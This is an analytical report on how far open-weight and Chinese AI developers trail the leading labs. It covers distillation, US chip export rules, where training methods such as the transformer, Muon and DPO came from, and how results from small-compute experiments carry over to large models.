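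The methods differ so much that it is hard to say whether the lag is getting shorter. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four, but the first covers almost three years and the second five months. In the analysis of 17 tests, the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since, but AISI found that it shrank on hacking tasks. Cloutier and colleagues are the most optimistic about followers. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. Three eras allow only two comparisons, which is weak evidence of a trend. Even if the pattern is real, the average lag could grow if the leaders start new eras more often.

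For some purposes, the exact length of the lag hardly matters. AISI regards it as the time defenders have to fix their systems before anyone can download a model with the same hacking skills as the leading one and strip out its safeguards. According to Epoch AI, in October GLM-5.3 created working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped, at about $1,000 per attack.

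### Papers, weights and people

The cheapest way for followers to learn from the leaders is to read published papers. The leaders now publish less about their best methods than Google did about the transformer, but the makers of open-weight models still describe theirs in some detail, so a method that one follower works out soon reaches the others.

Open weights spread capability more directly. The leading companies publish the weights of some models, but not of their best ones. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150, so an outsider who built on the open model would have started well behind.

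Staff who change jobs also know which experiments failed, and papers rarely report this. It is hard to tell how much these moves shorten the lag, because a company that can hire these researchers usually also has the money for compute.

### How DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the training method and hid the full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which worked in much the same way, and a paper explaining how to train it.

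DeepSeek started from V3, a language model it had finished the month before. In the first experiment, it gave the model maths and programming problems, marked the answers with simple programs, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. It showed the model no worked solutions. On AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. During training, the model also began to write longer answers and go back over its work.

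Those answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To fix this in the final R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 examples of good reasoning and added 200,000 on other subjects. It then trained V3 on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

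Epoch AI estimates that teaching V3 to reason added only about 18% to its training compute, from 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 to 4.0 × 10^24 for the May 2025 version of R1. These totals leave out failed experiments, but DeepSeek could probably skip many of those because OpenAI had already shown with o1 that the approach worked. Sutskever expects any new product to show competitors that its approach works.

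OpenAI's true lead was longer than 130 days. It had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 appeared, although it did not release o3 to customers until April 2025. On Epoch's index, o3 scored 144, while even the improved version of R1 released in May scored just under 140. R1's matching score also did not make it equally useful. Cloutier and colleagues write, with some exaggeration, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They say the first open models that could do much of what Anthropic's customers pay for appeared in the summer of 2026.

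R1 is good evidence that imitation is fast, but much weaker evidence about whether followers originate advances, because a lag measures when a developer reached a score, not where the method came from. DeepSeek did have inventions of its own, but its 130-day lag doesn't show that. A developer could also invent the next important method and still trail on every index because it has too few chips.

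### Distillation and the dispute over it

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own, weaker model on the answers. The weaker model learns from successful answers without having to find them by trial and error.

When DeepSeek published R1, it measured how much a small model benefits from learning from a stronger one. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family in two ways. After a long period of reinforcement learning alone, the model solved 47% of the AIME problems. After training on R1's 800,000 examples instead, it solved 72.6%.

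Followers have a strong reason to use distillation as a shortcut. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that looked like distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). In July, Moonshot had denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation, crediting it instead to original improvements in the model's architecture.

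Two hundred million exchanges is 250 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its smaller models. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they would total 400 billion tokens, less than 3% of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama-3 8B. Distilled text is therefore a small part of a model's training data, but a developer can use it in the late stages of training, where a small amount has a large effect. Even at GPT-6 Astra's public price of about $50 per million tokens, that much text would cost $20 million, far less than a leading developer spends on research.

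Anthropic's count is limited as evidence because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and can only infer what a customer does with the answers, and because the number of exchanges does not show how much any model improved. Better evidence would be a follower that slowed down after losing access to the model it was distilling. There are now signs of this at Z.ai, which planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If that report is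 right, one leader can't stop distillation alone, because a follower can go to whichever strong model is least protected.

The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that distillation explains only part of the Chinese lead in open models, since the Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong base models. In its view, distillation mainly helps with the expensive last step from a strong model to a nearly leading one. That fits the DeepSeek experiment, in which the Qwen model already contained a great deal of knowledge before DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train it to reason. If Sequoia is right, effective safeguards against distillation would lengthen the lag but not stop the followers.

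### What could lengthen the lag

The other pressure on Chinese developers is a US rule on chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. Export controls already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS, the US agency that administers export controls, says the rule should stop companies from avoiding the controls this way (BIS, 2026).

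A data centre that uses advanced US chips now needs a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" compute at about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to apply.

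That threshold is low for training a large model. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At a third of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about nine months for that run, not counting the experiments before it, and Moonshot's later models are bigger. A developer could rent just under the threshold in several places, but would then have to train one model over slow connections between data centres.

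Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its compute and prefers suppliers abroad. KIberblick cites reporting that chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3. People familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost access to these chips entirely, the interval between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. 陳 writes that Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, is renting more compute in Europe, and is planning talks about training on Chinese chips.

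By the formula above, increasing the time between models from six months to twelve adds three months to the average lag, even if each new model is as close to the leaders at release as before. With Kimi K3's figures, the average lag would rise from six months to nine and the longest from nine to fifteen. The effect on open-weight models as a whole would be smaller if Amazon, Mistral or a Chinese company with its own chips released models in between. Moonshot may also keep releasing smaller updates, since K3.1 Pro came out only about three months after K3's weights.

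These forecasts come from unnamed insiders and concern a rule that was about two weeks old at the start of December. BIS may also grant some licences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* emphasises that the government and the American companies are acting at the same time, which is probably worse for followers than either measure alone. A developer that loses access to its teacher model needs more compute to find good answers by trial and error, and the rule makes that compute harder to rent. Developers can still find ways to use less compute. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it perform like models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, better methods will have offset part of the shortage.

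Chinese developers could also lengthen the open-weight lag by keeping their models closed. Alibaba, which has published many Qwen models, sold Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as online services. So far this has had little effect on the quality of models the public can download. Epoch AI scores Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released for download three weeks later, at almost 152. But if Alibaba or Moonshot withheld a model clearly better than every open one, the open-weight lag would grow even though Chinese developers were no further behind the leaders.

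## Where the ideas behind today's models came from

The lags between models reveal little about where the ideas in them came from. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces 36 methods used to pre-train Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 back to the papers that introduced them. Meta and DeepSeek both described how they trained these models in detail. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow AI research.

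The list is evidence about breakthroughs in the sense of new ideas, but most of the 36 entries are modest improvements. Only a few, such as the transformer, changed the field on their own.

### Who invented the methods

Barnett labels 7 of the methods academic and 29 industry. "Industry" covers everything from Google to a small company in Shenzhen, and the list does not name employers. Sorting the methods by where their main authors worked at the time gives a clearer picture:

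| Employer | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 7 | FlashAttention, which calculates attention with less traffic to a chip's slower memory |
| Google, including DeepMind | 7 | The transformer |
| OpenAI | 1 | Training a model to fill a gap in the middle of a text |
| Anthropic | 0 | None |
| Meta | 6 | Training a model to predict several tokens at once |
| Microsoft | 3 | ZeRO, which avoids storing the same numbers on every chip |
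| Nvidia | 3 | Splitting each layer of a network across several chips |
| DeepSeek | 5 | Multi-head latent attention, which needs less memory for long texts |
| ServiceNow and Sea | 2 | Better schedules for passing work from chip to chip |
| Small companies | 2 | Rotary position embedding, which encodes how far apart words are |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 8 of the 36, and adding Meta brings the total to 14. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an earlier comparison of companies, credited Google, OpenAI and Meta with a large fraction of the innovations behind language models, which fits the total that includes Meta.

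The choice of models affects these totals, because developers tend to use and cite their own work. DeepSeek invented 5 of the 17 methods listed for its model, and Meta invented 4 of those listed for Llama 3. Excluding these nine leaves 27 methods, of which 8 came from Google and OpenAI, 7 from universities and 12 from other companies, nearly all of them large. So outsiders produced most of the ideas on the list, though few of them were short of money.

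Some of Barnett's labels are misleading. Barnett counts a method for running models with 8-bit numbers as American industry, but its lead author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington working with people at Meta. Barnett labels a study of how to select training data as academic, although Apple and the Toyota Research Institute took part.

The labels also leave out older work. Byte-pair encoding, which breaks words into fragments, is labeled a 2015 invention of the University of Edinburgh, but Philip Gage had published the underlying compression method in 1994. AdamW, from the University of Freiburg, improves on Adam, a parameter-update rule that Diederik Kingma in Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba in Toronto published in 2014. Kingma later worked at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Ba co-founded xAI.

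Many of the methods are still in use. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) published in September, uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU. RMSNorm, from the University of Edinburgh, keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and SwiGLU, from Google, is a formula applied within each layer. DeepSeek left its own multi-token prediction out of the main training run. For the later stages of training, it reported more and better training tasks but no new algorithms.

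### How much compute the ideas took

Barnett added up the computation used in all the experiments that each paper reports. Nine of the 36 methods needed a negligible amount. Most of these nine divide work among chips without changing the mathematical result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Testing them can still take a lot of hardware. One of Nvidia's methods needed the equivalent of about 480 H100s, though only for short tests.

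Another 12 took up to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP each, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2. Eight H100s running at a third of their peak speed could do that in nine days. The other 15 took more, up to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Meta's multi-token prediction. By this count, 21 of the 36 took no more compute than training GPT-2, a share Barnett describes as about half.

Barnett also finds that about half of the methods would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. This result is weaker than the first because the list gives hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 methods. Fourteen of those fit within eight H100s, one of them right at the limit. The 13 methods without figures include 12 of the 15 that took the most computation, so the true share is probably below half.

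Among methods that used more than negligible computation, the median was about 4 × 10^20 FLOP for those from universities and 10^22 FLOP for those from companies, some 25 times as much.

Ideas have also become more expensive to develop. Excluding methods that needed negligible computation, the computation used to develop a method grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), or tenfold every two and a half years. Computation per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of developing a method roughly doubled annually. Of the 22 methods published before 2023, 17 needed no more computation than GPT-2, compared with only 4 of the 14 published since.

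Both of the academic methods published since 2023 needed far more computing power than an ordinary university laboratory has. Researchers at Berkeley used the equivalent of 400 H100s to test a way of splitting very long texts across chips. The other method came from a study of data selection that used 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s a year and a half.

If these trends continue, the median new method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and, unless its computation is negligible, 10^24 FLOP. Those chips would take about five weeks to do that much computation, at a cost of $1.7 million if each chip costs an assumed $2 an hour. That is still a small fraction of what a leading company spends on a training run.

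These figures leave out a good deal:

- **Failed experiments.** Suppose one idea in ten works and the failures cost as much as the success. Each success then costs ten times the listed amount, and 15 of the 36 methods fit within GPT-2's compute instead of 21.
- **Later tests at scale.** Barnett counts only the paper that introduced a method. Showing that it also works in a large model can cost far more.
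- **Closed models.** Anything that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic invented and kept secret is missing, and it may have needed much more compute.

On the other hand, the listed amounts are what researchers happened to use, and some could have managed with less. Barnett expects researchers with tight limits to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

### Six methods the list leaves out

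Barnett covers only pre-training methods used in two models from 2024. The table adds four methods for later stages of training or for using a model, one alternative to the transformer's attention, and one newer pre-training method.

| Method | First published | First use in a large model | What the main inventors did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022 | Several joined or co-founded Anthropic |
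| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Google, 2022 | Google's PaLM, 2022 | Lead author went to OpenAI, then Meta |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Stanford and Google, 2022 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Lead author went to xAI, then founded a startup |
| Direct preference optimisation | Stanford, 2023 | Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2, 2023 | Went to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab |
| State-space models | Stanford, 2021 | AI21 Labs' Jamba, 2024 | Became professors and joined or founded startups |
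| Muon | Independent researchers, 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, 2025 | Lead author went to OpenAI |

In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce outputs that this network rates highly. In 2017, about 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work for one person, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. University researchers had already trained simple programs on people's approval in the 2000s, but the version that led to ChatGPT came from DeepMind and OpenAI, which was still a small laboratory. Both later became leaders in AI.

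Chain-of-thought reasoning means having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. When Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked solutions in front of each question, PaLM's score on a test of primary-school maths rose from 18% to 57%. The technique needs no training, but it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, and few people outside the leading companies had one in early 2022. Some outsiders had access through AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, and by 2020 its players had noticed that the model did better at arithmetic when a character explained each step. Later in 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score on one arithmetic test from 18% to 79%.

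STaR, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, is a strong candidate for the first use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, though who came first is debatable. The model attempts a problem many times, and the researchers train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeat the process. After this training, GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters built by volunteers, did about as well on a test of common sense as a model 30 times larger. OpenAI showed what such training could do in a leading model two and a half years later, with o1.

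DeepSeek's R1 relied on an algorithm that DeepSeek had published a year earlier, after testing it on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the others:

A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Earlier methods usually trained a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be, and DeepSeek saved that expense. So outsiders contributed a lot here, but OpenAI was the first to demonstrate the approach at scale.

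Direct preference optimisation simplifies training from human feedback by removing both the second network and the reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁ ÷ q₁) − log(p₂ ÷ q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, q₁ and q₂ are the same probabilities before training, β sets how freely the model may change, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. When training starts, p₁ equals q₁ and p₂ equals q₂, so the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected answer lowers the loss to 0.626.

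Stanford researchers tested direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's preferences between answers, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Within six months the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, had applied it to a model with 70 billion, which it could do because Meta had published the weights of Llama 2. Meta then used the method for Llama 3.

State-space models replace the transformer's attention, which has to make four times as many comparisons between words when a text doubles in length. A state-space model instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, h, and updates it with each new word x:

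h(new) = A × h(old) + B × x

In a state space model, doubling the length of the text only doubles the work. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao, then at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, introduced a version called Mamba, in which some settings, including the one that controls how each word enters the model's memory, depend on the current word. This lets the model retain information selectively. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, equivalent to about three weeks on eight H100s. The Israeli company AI21 Labs combined the design with attention in a 52-billion-parameter model, and Nvidia and others later built similar hybrids. The leading companies do not describe their designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them uses the idea.

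Muon came out of a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100s. It is an optimiser, the rule that updates a model's parameters after each batch. Adam treats the parameters as one long list, while Muon keeps them in the grids, or matrices, in which the network uses them. It splits each proposed update into

M = U × S × Vᵀ

where S holds the size of the change in each direction, and then applies U × Vᵀ alone. Every direction gets a step of equal size, and training can safely take larger steps. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, reported that this beat the contest's record by a factor of 1.35.

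The exact calculation is slow on AI chips, so the inventors approximated it by applying a polynomial several times. Mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, then worked out the best polynomial for each step. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), the contest's record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes, though other improvements also contributed.

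It was unclear whether Muon would suit large models. Moonshot had used it on one with 16 billion parameters, but *Dion* (2025) calculated that with the existing software, Muon would need about 24 seconds for each update of a model like Llama 3 405B. That adds up to nine months over the roughly one million updates in Llama's training run. Three months after that calculation, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. Z.ai adopted Muon for GLM 4.5, as the blogger varunneal notes, and DeepSeek used it for most of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

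Leading companies were the first to scale three of the six methods, and a nonprofit and two smaller companies were the first to scale the others. The list includes only methods that succeeded, so the even split means little. But it does show that outsiders can be the first to scale a method as well as the first to publish it. It doesn't show whether such methods help more or less as models grow.

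### Where the inventors went

The leading companies hired many of the outside inventors, usually after they had published their work. Keller Jordan, the lead author of Muon, now works at OpenAI. Hiring an inventor gives the leaders that person's next idea, but Moonshot and DeepSeek could still use Muon for free. Outsiders also hire inventors. Jianlin Su devised rotary position embedding at a small company, Zhuiyi Technology, and later joined Moonshot, where he wrote about why the company chose Muon.

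Researchers also leave the leading companies. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023. Seven founded startups, and the eighth went to OpenAI. Google rehired one of them, Noam Shazeer, through its 2024 deal with Character.ai, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two months later Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to launch a startup, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

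Most people who leave a leading AI company seem to join another large developer. Nolan reports that the data company Zeki analyzed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was still hiring two people for each one it lost, down from twelve in 2023. Zeki relies on public information and may miss some staff, but its figures suggest that knowledge moves more readily between the leading companies than out of them.

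### How much companies still publish

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that 22% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one company author in 2000, rising to 38% in 2020. Companies' share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Since then, companies have produced most notable models but have lost ground in research papers. Stanford HAI counts 87 notable models from companies in 2025, one from a university and five from joint projects. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences. They found that the share with a company author had declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, the number from companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

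Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, show a smaller decline. Based on the counts in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), the share of AI preprints with a company author fell from 39% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, among those with known affiliations. But almost a third of preprints in each year had unknown affiliations, and the number of papers with only company authors grew by 36% in 2025. Companies are therefore publishing more papers, but university research has grown faster.

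In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring more internal approvals. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing.

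Barnett's list may already show the effect. Google and OpenAI supplied 8 of its 24 methods up to May 2023 and none of the 12 after that. But Meta and DeepSeek invented most of the later methods for their own models. Excluding all the methods those two companies invented for their own models leaves 8 of 22 in the earlier period and none of 5 in the later one. Even if nothing had changed, there would be about a one in ten chance that none of those five came from Google or OpenAI.

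Other evidence of secrecy is stronger. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open source for only four. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University. Coakley and colleagues found that the papers companies do publish describe their experiments at least as fully as academic papers do. They suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage.

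Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to build on the leading companies' ideas and makes those companies' contribution look smaller than it is. Any count of published methods will increasingly favour outsiders, regardless of who invents more.

### What universities have to work with

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time in 2024, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. If the four chips were H100s, an experiment the size of GPT-2's training would take two and a half weeks, and the projected median experiment of 2028 would take 24 years.

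Universities would also struggle to pay for that experiment. The $1.7 million estimated above is 28% of what the median major research university spends on computing research in a year in the US states that receive the least federal research money, and 11% in the other states. Grants have also become harder to win. The US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new awards in 2025, and the success rate of applications fell from 26% to 19%.

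The main public programme in the United States is the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models from government and more than 25 private partners. It served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for coordination, training and support. The call for proposals excluded buying infrastructure (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*), so the award makes existing computers easier to use but does not add new ones.

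Major research universities get most of the benefit from shared national computing resources. From 2014 to 2023, their researchers made up 71% of the users and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

The leading companies provide some access themselves. *After the Award* (2026) lists programmes for academics, including two from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and a University of Toronto award paid in Claude credit. Such offers help people who study or use models, but they rarely let anyone test a new way of training a large one. They also leave the company in control. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when someone appeared to be using it to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

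Some governments have built machines large enough for bigger experiments. The Swiss consortium's largest national model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is six times the projected median for a new method in 2028. The consortium used up to 4,096 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and those could run an experiment of 10^24 FLOP in about nine days. A university group could therefore test ideas at that size on a public machine, if it could get most of the machine for more than a week.

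## Whether ideas found with little computing power hold at large scale

Eight H100s running at a third of their peak speed do about 8 × 10^20 operations in half a week, a 25,000th of the number used to train GPT-4. A small group can find new methods on its own if results at that size carry over to large models. Otherwise, it can propose ideas, but only somebody with far more compute can tell which are good. This section is about the step from a new idea to its first demonstration at scale.

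### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverted one technique at a time to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

| Newer technique | Older technique | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer | RMSNorm after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
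| Rotary position embedding | Fixed wave patterns that mark position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU, a simpler formula within each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each update | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original Model T. Replacing parts one by one therefore exaggerates how much each part matters. If a small group reports a 1.4-fold gain from a single change, the gain may be smaller for a developer who already uses the other techniques.

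The experiments left out three other sources of progress. Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures for these from other research: a factor of 2 for a design called mixture of experts, up to 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including them brings the total gain to 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, about 290 times as much.

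### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing gain could come from methods that help more as models grow. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The error above the floor fell as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, so the transformer's gain over the LSTM is

gain = constant × C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) = constant × C^0.39

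where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. For a typical notable model of 2023, which took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate three gains:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training text
- 2.6 from everything else they include, mostly mixture of experts

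Multiplied together, and allowing for rounding, these give 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out in logarithms:

(log 352 + log 3.7) ÷ log 3,360 = (2.55 + 0.57) ÷ 3.53 = 88%

The transformer alone accounts for 72%.

One rule that researchers derived from small models failed in large ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train a bigger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should instead both grow by a factor of about 3.2, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way.

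Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives the newer rule a gain of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. A group whose largest run took half a day on eight H100s would hardly have noticed the mistake in the older rule. Later researchers attributed the mistake to the small size of Kaplan's models, some parameters his group had not counted, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. More careful small experiments could have avoided the last two problems. The estimate of 3.7 depends on developers having followed each rule while it was current, which is unclear for many models.

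The figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest transformers in these experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by a factor of about 65,000. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of that gain. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

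The share credited to scale-dependent methods may be too low. Mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of a model's many sub-networks, and Gundlach and colleagues give it a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20 at 10^20, both of which rise with compute. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share to 97%. Better data could account for much of the rest. Epoch AI thinks it may explain most of the progress that earlier estimates credited to algorithms.

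### Why the transformer showed up on eight chips

These results suggest that the biggest ideas mainly benefit developers with a lot of compute. But Google's researchers could see the transformer's advantage on a single machine with eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain was already about 77-fold at the amounts of compute usual in 2017, large enough to notice easily, and it kept growing afterwards.

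Measuring the transformer's steeper curve also took little computing power. The final experiments ran for three days on eight Nvidia V100s, chips that date from 2017. So a small group can look for methods whose benefit depends on scale by training models of several sizes and comparing the slopes, instead of comparing two models of the same size.

This works less well for a method that starts out behind. Suppose a new design needs five times as much compute as a transformer in small models, but gains on it with scale as quickly as the transformer gained on the LSTM. It would catch up after compute had grown about 60-fold. A group that tested only one small size would reject the design, while a group that tested several would see the gap narrowing but would still have to persuade somebody to pay for a larger run of a design that was behind. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods may exist,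 but give no example.

The leaders have an advantage because a good method becomes easier to recognise as compute increases. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer. Today, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, so a researcher with a large computer would need little talent to notice the improvement. Small groups therefore have the best chance of finding methods that already show gains at their scale, while the leaders may be first to find methods that show gains only at larger scale, because they can run bigger tests.

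Some methods lose their value as compute grows. Forethought cites research finding that filtering the training data helps small models but hurts when there is enough compute to learn from all of it. A small group could therefore correctly report that filtering helps, and a leading company would still be wrong to adopt it.

### What compute explains in finished models

Mertens and colleagues looked at the question from the other end, using 809 finished models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, with the compute that went into training them:

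ln[y ÷ (1 − y)] = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures whatever one company does consistently better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. They estimate β at 0.79, so a model that scores 30% would score 49% with ten times the compute.

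Compute accounts for roughly 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Over the same time, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in scores, the developer explains 14%, and 47% is specific to individual models.

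Proprietary technique matters more in small models. Some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers do. Nvidia and Microsoft have the highest estimates, which are almost equal, though neither company is among the leaders. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9, but they are too imprecise to show that either company does better than the small developers. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, so a company's proprietary techniques do not work reliably even in its own models. Part of this spread probably comes from models that specialise in something other than the test, and from errors in the compute figures.

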